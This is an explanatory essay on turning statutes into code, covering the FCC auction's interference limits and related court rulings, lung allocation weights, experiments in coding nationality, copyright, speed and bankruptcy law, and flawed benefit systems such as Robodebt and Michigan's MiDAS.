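NAB gave the example of a New York station with seven interfering neighbors, which it said could lose 2 to 3 percent. The FCC replied that this figure included interference that viewers already experienced. NAB also expected fewer stations to sell than the staff had assumed, and feared that this would crowd the remaining channels. The FCC answered that fewer sales would mean less cleared spectrum and more channels left for television, with the same limits on every pair. The simulations gave consistent results at participation rates from 80 to 100 percent, which is good evidence that large total losses would be rare. The owner of a station with such losses could still object, because the statute protects "each broadcast television licensee."

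NAB also wanted extra protection for stations that had already lost 10 percent or more of their potential viewers to interference. The FCC refused this too. It measured every station against its own audience on the statutory date, so these stations could lose a little more, like any other station.

The FCC argued that a cap would slow the software's search. A bidding round might require tens of thousands of feasibility checks. With only pairwise limits, the software could stop as soon as it found an arrangement that avoided every forbidden pair. With a 1 percent cap on total interference, it would then have to calculate the total for every other station that might need a channel, and search again if any station exceeded the cap. The FCC warned that the number of checks might grow exponentially, and noted that no commenter had suggested a way around this.

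The cap is easy to write as mathematics. For each station, the losses caused by all its neighbors must add up to no more than 1 percent. The sum counts some viewers twice, because two neighbors may disturb the same household, so this cap would be stricter than the one NAB had asked for, never looser. It is harder to say whether software could have enforced it in time. Newman and colleagues chose a type of solver that suits yes-or-no conditions, and they say they did not look closely at alternatives such as integer programming, which handles sums more naturally. The FCC had good reason to expect that a cap would slow its solver, but a different solver might have been fast enough.

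The FCC concluded from this technical problem that a step which would endanger the auction would sacrifice one of the statute's goals, and so was not "reasonable" given the simulation results. The argument is sound for this statute because what counts as a reasonable effort ordinarily depends on what is practicable. It would have failed if Congress had simply ordered the FCC to preserve every station's audience. It may also stop holding as solvers improve, because the same words might require a cap in a new auction if a later solver can check one in seconds.

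Computing limits also determined how finely the auction rules measured interference with the new mobile licenses. In *Comment Sought on Competitive Bidding Procedures for Broadcast Incentive Auction 1000* (2014), the FCC proposed to estimate county by county how far television signals would impair these licenses, because optimization software could solve a problem of that size in a reasonable time. Staff were testing thresholds between 10 and 20 percent of a county's population. In their example with a 10 percent threshold, a county where 51 percent of people would be affected counts as fully impaired, and one where 2 percent would be affected counts as clear. This affected what mobile companies could buy but not the duty to preserve television service.

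The FCC refused to make the 1 percent cap a constraint, but it used the same figure in two weaker ways, which it called a "safety valve". First, because speed would matter less once bidding had ended, it planned to have an optimizer look for a final channel plan that minimized total interference above 1 percent. Other objectives, such as moving fewer stations, could take priority over this one. Second, a station that still had a predicted loss above 1 percent under the final plan could apply early for another channel or for expanded facilities. The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) put this into effect. It announced a file showing which stations were likely to lose more than 1 percent, and limited the first application window to these and a few other groups. Officials would then handle the cases that the coded limit had allowed.

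### What the court upheld in 2015

NAB and Sinclair Broadcast Group, an owner of television stations, challenged the FCC's rules in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the rules. Judge Srinivasan (2015), in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*, applied the *Chevron* test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1984. Under that test, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable.

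The opinion covers the software and other choices that went into the constraints, but it does not rule on the 0.5 percent figure or the 1 percent cap. The statute required the FCC to use "the methodology described in OET Bulletin 69". The broadcasters argued that this required the FCC to keep the computer program and data it would have used in February 2012, including population figures from the 2000 census. The FCC had instead written a new program and used the 2010 census. The court held that a methodology is different from the software and data used to apply it, and noted that the bulletin allows people to use their own programs. An agency can therefore improve its code without new legislation if the statute fixes only the method, though a statute could fix more.

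The broadcasters also complained about terrain. Hills block different frequencies differently, so a station that changes channel may lose some viewers even if no other station interferes with it. The FCC had decided not to rule out channel assignments because of these losses, and the pairwise constraints did not measure them, so a station could satisfy every constraint and still lose part of its audience. The court accepted this because the FCC could consider the goal of freeing spectrum when deciding which efforts were reasonable. Quoting an earlier case, Srinivasan wrote that the term "opens a rather large area for the free play of agency discretion".

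For similar reasons, the court let the FCC ignore interference in places where nobody lives. It also let the FCC leave out small relay stations that fill gaps in a main station's coverage, because the statute's definition of a protected licensee did not include them.

Sinclair also argued that the FCC had interpreted a different phrase too loosely. The statute let the FCC buy a station's rights only if "at least two competing licensees" took part in the reverse auction. The FCC turned this into a simple test that any two applicants in the country could satisfy if they were not under common control. The court found the phrase ambiguous and accepted the FCC's explanation that all the sellers were competing for the same pool of money.

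### What changed after *Chevron*

The U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. They can still learn from the agency's experience and expertise. The Court also recognized that some statutes, when best read, give the agency discretion, and it cited "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave agencies flexibility. The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

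An agency that writes constraints therefore has to know whether a statutory phrase has a meaning for courts to find or leaves the agency a choice. "Competing licensees" looks like a phrase whose meaning courts must find. A court today would have to decide for itself whether two stations at opposite ends of the country compete, not just whether the FCC's answer is permissible. The FCC might still win, since the 2015 court said it was "hard-pressed" to find a better definition. The FCC might also win on "methodology", because the same court thought the agency's reading matched the word's ordinary meaning.

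"All reasonable efforts" is closer to the Court's examples of flexible language. A court would probably uphold a limit like 0.5 percent as a use of delegated discretion, but the agency would have to defend it with reasons. The FCC could point to an existing rule, 100 simulations, and written answers to the broadcasters' objections. An agency whose engineers chose a threshold because it looked sensible would have much less evidence to support it.

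*Loper Bright* does not reopen the auction case, because the Court stated that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent. But an agency making a new choice cannot yet know how strictly a judge will review the number in its code. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), an article from an advocacy group critical of *Chevron*, counts the policing of delegated discretion among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open.

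### Weights for donated lungs

A federal regulation sets goals for the allocation policies of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting lists. The policies must rest on sound medical judgment and make the best use of donated organs. They should avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, promote patients' access to transplants, and place organs efficiently. Where a patient lives or is listed may count only as far as the other requirements make it necessary. The regulation does not specify how much weight each goal gets when two conflict.

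The network used to offer lungs first to patients in the donor's local service area, so a very sick patient just outside the boundary could be passed over for a healthier one inside it. In November 2017, a 21-year-old woman in New York who needed new lungs sued the federal government over this rule. Within days, the network replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The circle was less arbitrary, but a patient 249 nautical miles away still came ahead of a sicker one at 251.

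In March 2023 the network replaced this system with a single score out of 100, and distance became one factor among several. At launch, the maximum points were:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency (risk of dying without a transplant) | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Patient is under 18 | 20 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 5 |
| Blood type that is harder to match | 5 |
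| Height that is harder to match | 5 |
| Immune system that rejects many donors | 5 |
| Travel cost and effort | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 5 |

The score adds up the points a patient earns on each factor. Suppose two adults are otherwise equal. One earns 20 points for urgency, 12.5 for expected survival and 2 for the two travel factors combined, for a total of 34.5. The other earns 15 for urgency, 15 for expected survival and 9 for travel, for a total of 39. The less urgent patient is offered the lungs first, mainly because she is closer. If both were equally far away, the more urgent patient would be offered them first. A patient can make up for five fewer points on urgency with five more points from any other factor.

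Patients whose blood type or body size rules out the donor's lungs are excluded, whatever their score. The lung system thus treats compatibility as a hard limit and uses weights to rank the patients who remain.

The first results showed that patients with blood type O received transplants less often under the new system than before. These patients can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. In September 2023 the network corrected the formula by giving type O patients more points for their blood type. The network found the fault by comparing results across groups of patients. Checking single allocations could not have revealed it, since every patient received the score that the formula prescribed.

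### Limits and weights compared

The FCC's limit gives each station a protection it can check. A proposed assignment that would make a station lose 0.6 percent of its viewers to one neighbor breaks the rule, however much money the auction would gain from it. The rule does not protect a station from losses below the limit, and losses from several neighbors can add up. The lung score has no such limit. It accounts for small differences and avoids the sudden change at mile 250, but it does not guarantee any patient a minimum level of consideration for urgency or any other goal.

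Limits suit a law that gives each person or company its own claim, as the Spectrum Act did for each station, while weights suit a law that lists goals for sharing out something scarce, such as donor lungs. Lungs given to one patient are unavailable to the others, so a guarantee for every patient is impossible. But a weight is a poor way to express a listed goal that is really a prohibition. The regulation comes close to a prohibition when it restricts the use of a patient's place of residence. The ten points for travel and closeness are lawful only if efficient placement or another permitted goal requires them.

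Congress gave the FCC the job of repacking, and the commissioners adopted the 0.5 percent limit after public notice and comment. Because staff had published the interference data, outsiders could test the limits. Kearns and Dworkin (2014) used the data in *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions*, conducted on behalf of AT&T, to calculate the minimum number of stations that would have to go off the air. They found that the border and other domain restrictions raised this minimum by about 50, whatever amount of spectrum the FCC cleared. NAB criticized the staff's early practice of using one stand-in channel for a whole band, and the later files used the actual channels. Some commenters still said they could not respond properly without the staff's own simulation software. The FCC disagreed, saying it had published the data and explained the method in enough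 detail for others to build their own.

The transplant network, a body of transplant hospitals, professionals, patients and donor families that works under federal contract and supervision, set the lung weights. Its lung committee asked professionals, patients and the public to compare the goals in pairs, simulated different weights, and took public comments before the board approved the policy in 2021. These steps gave affected people a say, but the federal health department did not adopt the weights as its own regulation. In 2019, hospitals and patients challenged a new liver policy, arguing that the department should have sent it to an advisory committee and published it for comment in the Federal Register. A federal appeals court rejected that argument.

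Weights are also harder to challenge in court than boundaries. The patient who sued in 2017 could show that a line on a map kept lungs from her. A patient who loses by two points today would have to show that closeness to the donor should be worth three points instead of five, and the regulation contains no number a judge could compare with either.

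## How accurately can a statute be translated into code?

In the summer of 1983, a student at Imperial College London put most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into code in two months. In later experiments, several people coded the same law, and their programs usually differed. In the one experiment that scored the programs against the law, 13 of 15 gave wrong or incomplete advice. Vague terms such as "undue hardship" caused some of the problems, but coders also made mistakes on provisions that lawyers regard as clear.

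### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

For *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues chose the Act because it consists largely of definitions and because courts had not yet had time to interpret it. Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules without expert legal help. The pages she left out mostly amended or repealed other laws, created offenses, or left decisions to the Secretary of State.

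The researchers used Prolog, a programming language that states each rule in the form "A if B and C". To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of its conditions by applying another rule, looking up a stored fact or asking the user. Afterwards it can list the rules it used, so an official can compare each step with the Act. The method worked well because citizenship mostly depends on things like when and where a person was born and the status of their parents.

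The Act also contains vague conditions, such as good character and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumes that a person meets them and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Someone still has to judge Peter's character, but COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, points out that this approach spares the programmers from representing the concept at all.

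The researchers treated discretion in much the same way. One provision lets the Secretary of State replace a twelve-month limit with six years in special circumstances. They wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the added condition that the Secretary has decided to allow the longer period. An optimizer could use the Secretary's decision as a fact in the file, like the warrant flag in New York's tax system, but only after the Secretary had made it.

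Sergot and colleagues ran only a limited number of test cases and never meant the program for official use, so its error rate is unknown. They also found no rigorous way to prove that the rules matched the Act. They wrote a rule, then rewrote it when they found that a later section changed its meaning.

### One provision, line by line

Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if at least one parent is a British citizen or settled in the country at the time. Section 1(2) deals with abandoned babies. It tells officials to presume that a newborn found in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Put into plain English, with small changes, the researchers' rule reads:

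1. A child becomes a citizen under section 1(2) on a given date
2. if someone found the child abandoned in the United Kingdom on that date,
3. and the child was then a newborn infant,
4. and the date was January 1, 1983, or later,
5. and nobody has shown that the child was born abroad,
6. and nobody has shown that the child was born before January 1, 1983,
7. and nobody has shown that neither parent met the test in section 1(1).

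An official can take lines 2 and 4 straight from a report of the discovery. Line 3 contains an undefined term, because the Act does not say at what age a baby stops being newborn. Sergot and colleagues could leave that question to the user. A programmer who wanted the program to run without user input might write "less than 28 days old" instead. A baby found at 30 days old would then lose the presumption because of an age limit that Parliament did not set.

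Line 7 contains a cross-reference that leads well beyond section 1(1). Section 50 defines "settled" and treats a man as the father of only his legitimate children. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate if the parents marry later, and section 48 covers a child whose parent dies before the birth. Whether a man counts as a parent can therefore change over time. The researchers had started with the condition "is a parent of" and had to add a date to it in every rule that used it.

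The exception, "unless the contrary is shown", produces lines 5 to 7. Prolog handles "not" with a shortcut called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This works for most exceptions, since it is reasonable to apply the general rule when nothing suggests an exception. It fails in line 7 if the programmer codes "neither parent met the test" as "the program cannot find a parent who met the test". When nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent, concludes that neither qualified and refuses the baby citizenship. Parliament intended the opposite, so this version of the rule is too tight. The researchers fixed it by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only after someone had identified both parents.

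Their version still departs from the Act in one respect. It dates citizenship from the day someone finds the baby, whereas the Act implies that it begins at birth. They accepted the difference because the exact date of birth is usually unknown.

Translating the Act also revealed a gap in it. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualified, the rule's logic requires the program to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, and Sergot and colleagues suspect that its drafters had not thought of the case.

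### The speed-limit experiment

Programmers can code even a speed limit very differently, though it looks easier to code than a nationality law because the program only has to compare two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti used a sensor to record a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers asked 52 programmers without legal training, each working alone, to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*

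The programmers agreed on the speed limit but had to decide what counts as one offense. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading or two and writes a ticket, so the law's drafters did not have to consider a continuous record. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the choice that arises when a sensor keeps one. If the sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays over the limit for three minutes, a program can count 180 offenses or one. If the driver drops below the limit for two seconds in the middle, it can also count two.

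Programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the speed limit. On hilly roads, the test car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it. Police officers usually ignore an excess of a few miles per hour, but a program does so only if someone writes in a tolerance, and the written limit does not specify one.

The way a program counts offenses greatly affects a penalty or an average constraint. At $100 per violation, those three minutes cost either $100 or $18,000, and an optimizer planning delivery routes would behave very differently under the two amounts. A hard constraint avoids the counting problem because it forbids every reading above the limit. But without a margin, it would also forbid what the test car did on the hills.

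### Agreement among legally trained coders

The 52 programmers may have disagreed so widely because they had no legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act to three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger coding project. The assistants used Turnip, a language that can mark an action as obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt and let an exception override a general rule.

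In the first week each of them separately coded four exceptions to copyright, which allow people to use protected works for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. They had up to seven and a half hours. In the second week they first agreed on a list of key terms in a two-hour meeting, then separately coded three other sections.

Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two coders' work by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number they had written. If one coder wrote 60 terms, another wrote 40 and 10 of them matched, the similarity would be 10/50, or 20 percent. The researchers calculated this for terms and for complete rules, and repeated it after a manual cleanup. The averages for the three pairs of coders were:

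| | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleanup | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleanup | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The cleanup standardized capital letters, verb tenses and small words such as "the", and repaired some rules that would not run. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about spelling and style. The meeting probably helped too, but the size of its effect is uncertain because there were three coders and the sections differed from week to week.

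These figures do not measure legal accuracy. Coders who fully agree on the law may still get a low score, because "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. A high score may mean that everyone made the same mistake. Comparing the individual rules is more informative. Section 40(2), for example, lists matters that a decision-maker must consider before calling a use of a work fair. Two coders marked these as obligations, and the third did not. The third version is too loose, because a program based on it could not flag an official's failure to consider the list.

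The coders also differed on the exception for "research or study". One coder made the phrase a single term, while another split it into eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. The finer version fits the case law better, because in a 1990 case an Australian court considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. The coders could not have learned this from the statute, and they had been told to code only the statute.

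### Lawyers and programmers on the same team

Many scholars recommend that programmers work with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Code-ifying the Law* with 15 teams. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool, and all finished early. The researchers recorded the teams at work and then ran each tool on invented debtors.

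The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts for fraud and for child support and other family support. It also lists certain educational debts, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". All courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment. A person who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the support but may have the loan cancelled.

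Only two of the 15 tools got this structure right, one from each kind of team. Some tools showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that relief from a student loan was possible. Several programmers read the provisions as dependent on each other and concluded that a debtor could get rid of a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Two of them noticed during the session that this seemed wrong but decided it was what the text meant.

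The law students generally understood the provision, but the code did not reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines or flowcharts for their partners, which often left out what should happen to a person with several debts. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool. In the mixed team that succeeded, the members spent much longer explaining the law and the code to each other, and the law student eventually wrote instructions structured much like a program.

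The experiment is too small to show whether a lawyer reduces structural errors, since only one of the six mixed teams and one of the nine programmer-only teams succeeded. The evidence about the vague phrase "undue hardship" is clearer. All six mixed teams recognized it as ambiguous, and none of the programmer-only teams did. Six of the programmer-only teams repeated the words and left the user to interpret them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the phrase and treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

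Five of those six mixed teams then made the phrase stricter than the law, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Most US courts ask, among other things, whether repayment would prevent the debtor from maintaining a "minimal" standard of living. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number. But courts have canceled the loans of people who were not poor by that measure. Another team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges allow debtors small comforts such as a pet or a television.

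These teams looked for limits that a computer could test, and the clearest ones they found were harsh. A clear limit can also be too loose, as the FCC's pairwise limit could be for a station with several new neighbors. The direction of the error depends on who sets the limit and what they want from it.

Few participants recognized the weakness of their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a public advice site, and 15 would have let court clerks without legal training use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted use on a public advice site, but none accepted use by clerks to decide cases.

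Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at nonprofits and legal hackathons, where inexperienced teams work quickly. They warn against applying the results to companies that have refined tax software for decades. A government department with time, money and expert lawyers should do better than 2 in 15. It would still need to test the program on people to whom several provisions apply at once, because the teams' own trial runs missed most of these errors.

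### Languages that follow the statute

Some computer scientists have tried to reduce such errors by designing programming languages around the way legislatures write. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced one called Catala in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, placing each passage of the law in the file with its code directly beneath. A general rule in Catala applies unless an exception does. If two exceptions apply and the code does not rank them, the program reports a conflict for people to resolve.

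Merigoux and his colleagues used Catala to code France's family benefits and found an error in the government's own implementation. Researchers have since used it for French housing benefits. The side-by-side layout of law and code also helps when the legislature amends an article, because a programmer can go straight to the code for that article.

Grimmelmann's *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a similar project, M++, for the French tax code. The language follows the tax code clause by clause, as if the law were a program for lawyers and accountants to run. M++ also lends itself to proofs of correctness, which make tax calculations more reliable. These proofs can show that the computer follows the programmer's rules but not that the rules match the statute, so the difficulty that Sergot and colleagues met in the 1980s remains.

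The "rules as code" movement proposes writing the code earlier. In a 2020 report for the OECD, James Mohun and Alex Roberts suggested that governments publish an official version of their rules that computers can use, alongside the ordinary text. In the most ambitious approach, called co-drafting, officials write both versions together, so a drafter who found a gap like the one in the law on abandoned babies could fix it before the legislature voted. Sergot and colleagues saw the same possibility when they demonstrated their program in January 1984 to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act.

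An official coded version would also spare businesses and agencies from each translating the law themselves, but any error in it would spread to everyone who relied on it. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that people long treated coding law as largely literal translation, and that researchers now question this and look for ways to interpret the law as they code it.

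### Language models as drafters

Coding legislation by hand is slow. A proficient coder reportedly manages four or five pages a day, which gives agencies a strong reason to have a language model write the first draft. A model can produce code quickly, and having it follow a naming convention would remove many of the differences Witt and colleagues had to clean up. Someone still has to decide whether "research or study" is one condition or two, and a draft that runs without errors may still get this wrong.

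The experiments with people suggest how to check a model's work. Testing a model's draft on invented debtors with every combination of debts would expose a structural error, just as it did in the teams' tools. Agreement among five drafts from one model would be weaker evidence, because the drafts could share a misreading, as several human teams did about fraud debts and student loans. Test cases also need correct answers that do not come from the model. A lawyer can supply these where the law is clear. But US courts follow two different tests for "undue hardship", so the answer there may depend on where the debtor lives.

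### The objection from open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) helps explain why some provisions are hard to code. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture", so that they apply clearly to familiar cases and uncertainly at the edges. A ban on vehicles in a park covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every such case, and Hart thought they should not try to settle all of them in advance. Witt and colleagues note that legislatures sometimes choose vague words on purpose, for example so that a law can apply to technology that does not exist yet.

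In *Freezing the future and scaling the past*, Hildebrandt objects that code requires someone to choose an interpretation before the cases arrive, and the program then applies it to all of them until someone rewrites it. In a position paper, she also warns of courts and public administrations that depend heavily on systems running "software code defined in the past". Her objection applies to clear words as well as vague ones, because a new judgment can make a reading wrong even if it was correct when the programmer adopted it. Australian coders cannot avoid this risk by asking a court beforehand, since courts there rule only on actual disputes.

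Defenders of coded law can reply that agencies have always fixed interpretations in advance. A manual that tells staff to treat two letters and a telephone call as "all reasonable efforts" fixes an interpretation just as a program does. Code at least makes the choice explicit, and if the agency publishes the code, outsiders can run their own cases through it. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that the process of turning legal text into rules implicitly contains an explanation of the text.

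Hart's argument explains the trouble with "undue hardship" but not most of the errors in the bankruptcy tools. Thirteen teams made errors about how three kinds of debt relate to each other, which courts do not disagree about. The drivers' speed limit also contained no vague word. Hildebrandt's argument better explains the difficulty there, because each programmer had to decide in advance what an officer would have decided at the roadside.

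The same experiment partly supports the defenders, because it exposed a choice the law had left open about how to count offenses. But the researchers could see that choice because they had 52 programs to compare. A driver who received 180 tickets from one program would not see the other ways the offenses could have been counted.

The bankruptcy tools give less support. A bankruptcy lawyer who read the code would see at once that the poverty line was too strict, but a debtor who used the tool would see only a question about income and might give up a good claim after answering it. Code therefore exposes an interpretation mainly to people who can read the code and know the law, and the programmer-only teams lacked the legal knowledge. A clerk who follows a manual can also notice that a case is unusual and ask a supervisor, while a program will do this only if someone has written that step into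 it.

Sergot and colleagues left the question of "good character" to a person instead of fixing the phrase's meaning. This meets both objections for that phrase, because the person can consider the individual case and any recent judgments. It is practical when an official decides one application at a time, but not for software like the FCC's, which could not stop at every check to ask an official.

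## How did benefit systems come to apply rules the law did not contain?

The faulty bankruptcy tools advised only invented debtors, so nobody lost money, but government agencies have made similar mistakes in systems that decide on real benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and renewal software in 28 US states wrongly ended health coverage for about 420,000. The law was mostly clear where the code was wrong. Two agencies replaced the legally relevant fact with one that was easier to obtain, another did not update its software after the law changed, and many states tested the eligibility of whole households when they should have tested each person's.

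All five systems below were rule engines, not optimizers.

| System | What the law required | What the code did | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Evidence of income in each fortnight | Averaged a year's income and billed people who did not disprove the result | Unlawful proxy, reversed burden of proof |
| MiDAS (Michigan) | Evidence of intentional deception | Treated a data mismatch followed by silence as fraud | Unlawful proxy, reversed burden of proof |
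| Targeted Compliance Framework (Australia) | From April 2022, a decision on whether to cancel | Cancelled automatically | Outdated law |
| Medicaid renewals (US states) | A check on each person | A check on the whole household | Wrong unit |
| BOSCO (Spain) | An energy discount for people who meet set conditions | Critics allege errors in applying the conditions | Unknown while the code was secret |

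A proxy is an easily measured fact that stands in for the one the law asks about.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, calculates them fortnight by fortnight, and a person who earns more in a fortnight receives less. To reclaim a past payment, it needs to know what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office could supply only a total for the year. According to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, the Department of Human Services began a scheme in 2015 that looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. To estimate fortnightly earnings, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads the annual total evenly over the year.

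The lawful calculation for one person can be written as:

debt = Σₜ [pₜ − b(yₜ)]

In fortnight t, pₜ is the amount Centrelink paid her, yₜ is what she earned, and b(yₜ) is the benefit due at those earnings. The sum covers only the fortnights in which Centrelink paid her. Robodebt's averaging replaced every yₜ with Y/26, where Y is her income for the whole year.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (Amounts are in Australian dollars.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, reports truthfully that she has no income, and receives $600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings in any of those fortnights.

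The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175. The averaged calculation therefore puts her overpayment at $425 in each of 13 fortnights, so her bill is 13 × 425 = $5,525.

Someone who was on the benefit all year could also get a false bill. Suppose a casual worker earns $2,600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and reports both. He correctly receives $0 and then $600. His average income is $1,300 a fortnight, which would reduce his benefit to $25, so the formula calculates an overpayment of $550 for each pair of fortnights. Averaging can also miss a real debt. If another worker alternates between earning $300 and nothing, and never reports the $300, Centrelink overpays her $75 each time she fails to report it. Her average is $150, and the formula calculates no debt.

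The method is reliable for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, an Australian professor who analyzed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out on the policy site Austaxpolicy that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic and tax years don't coincide, so a summer job and months of study may fall in the same tax year.

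An annual figure could still have been a good reason to ask questions. According to the legal magazine LSJ, officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt used it as the only evidence of a debt, which LSJ says effectively moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipient. The woman in the example could clear herself with payslips showing when she had worked, but she might have to find them five years after leaving the job, and without them she would be held to a debt she had never owed.

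Published totals of the harm measure different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000.

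People outside the government recognized the mistake years before the scheme ended. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, and he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

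The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. Victims and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement that year. Holmes thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex to set up. SBS reports that she preferred that the government raise welfare payments in general. Welfare groups welcomed the idea, though one said victims still needed compensation.

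An optimizer that selected people to pursue by the size of their estimated debt could have made the same error more harmful. It would tend to select those whose pay varied most over the year, because averaging their pay creates the largest false debts.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began replacing its software when it was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought it had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called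 MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and said it ran on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules.

People who had lost benefits sued the contractors and agency staff. An earlier opinion in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, sets out the process largely as the plaintiffs described it:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. It spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of them.
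2. If the figures did not match, it flagged the claim as possible fraud and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits.
3. If the person chose an answer that the program treated as an admission, or did not reply within ten days, it found that they had deceived the agency intentionally.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of four times that amount.

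Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, his pay is $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden $500 in earnings in each week he claimed benefits. If the agency paid him $2,400 in benefits and he doesn't answer the questionnaire, it will demand the $2,400 back plus a $9,600 penalty.

The first step uses the same proxy as Robodebt, and the third adds a more serious error. A mismatch might show that the agency overpaid someone, but neither the mismatch nor the person's failure to reply can show what they intended. The plaintiffs said that the agency sent many questionnaires only to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended, and failed to send others at all. MiDAS also checked claims going back six years, so many of the people it flagged no longer had any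 reason to log in.

The state later reviewed the results in two groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. The second group contained roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these, or 47.5 percent. By May 2017, the agency had withdrawn 27,837 of the 36,881 findings reviewed across both groups, or about three in four.

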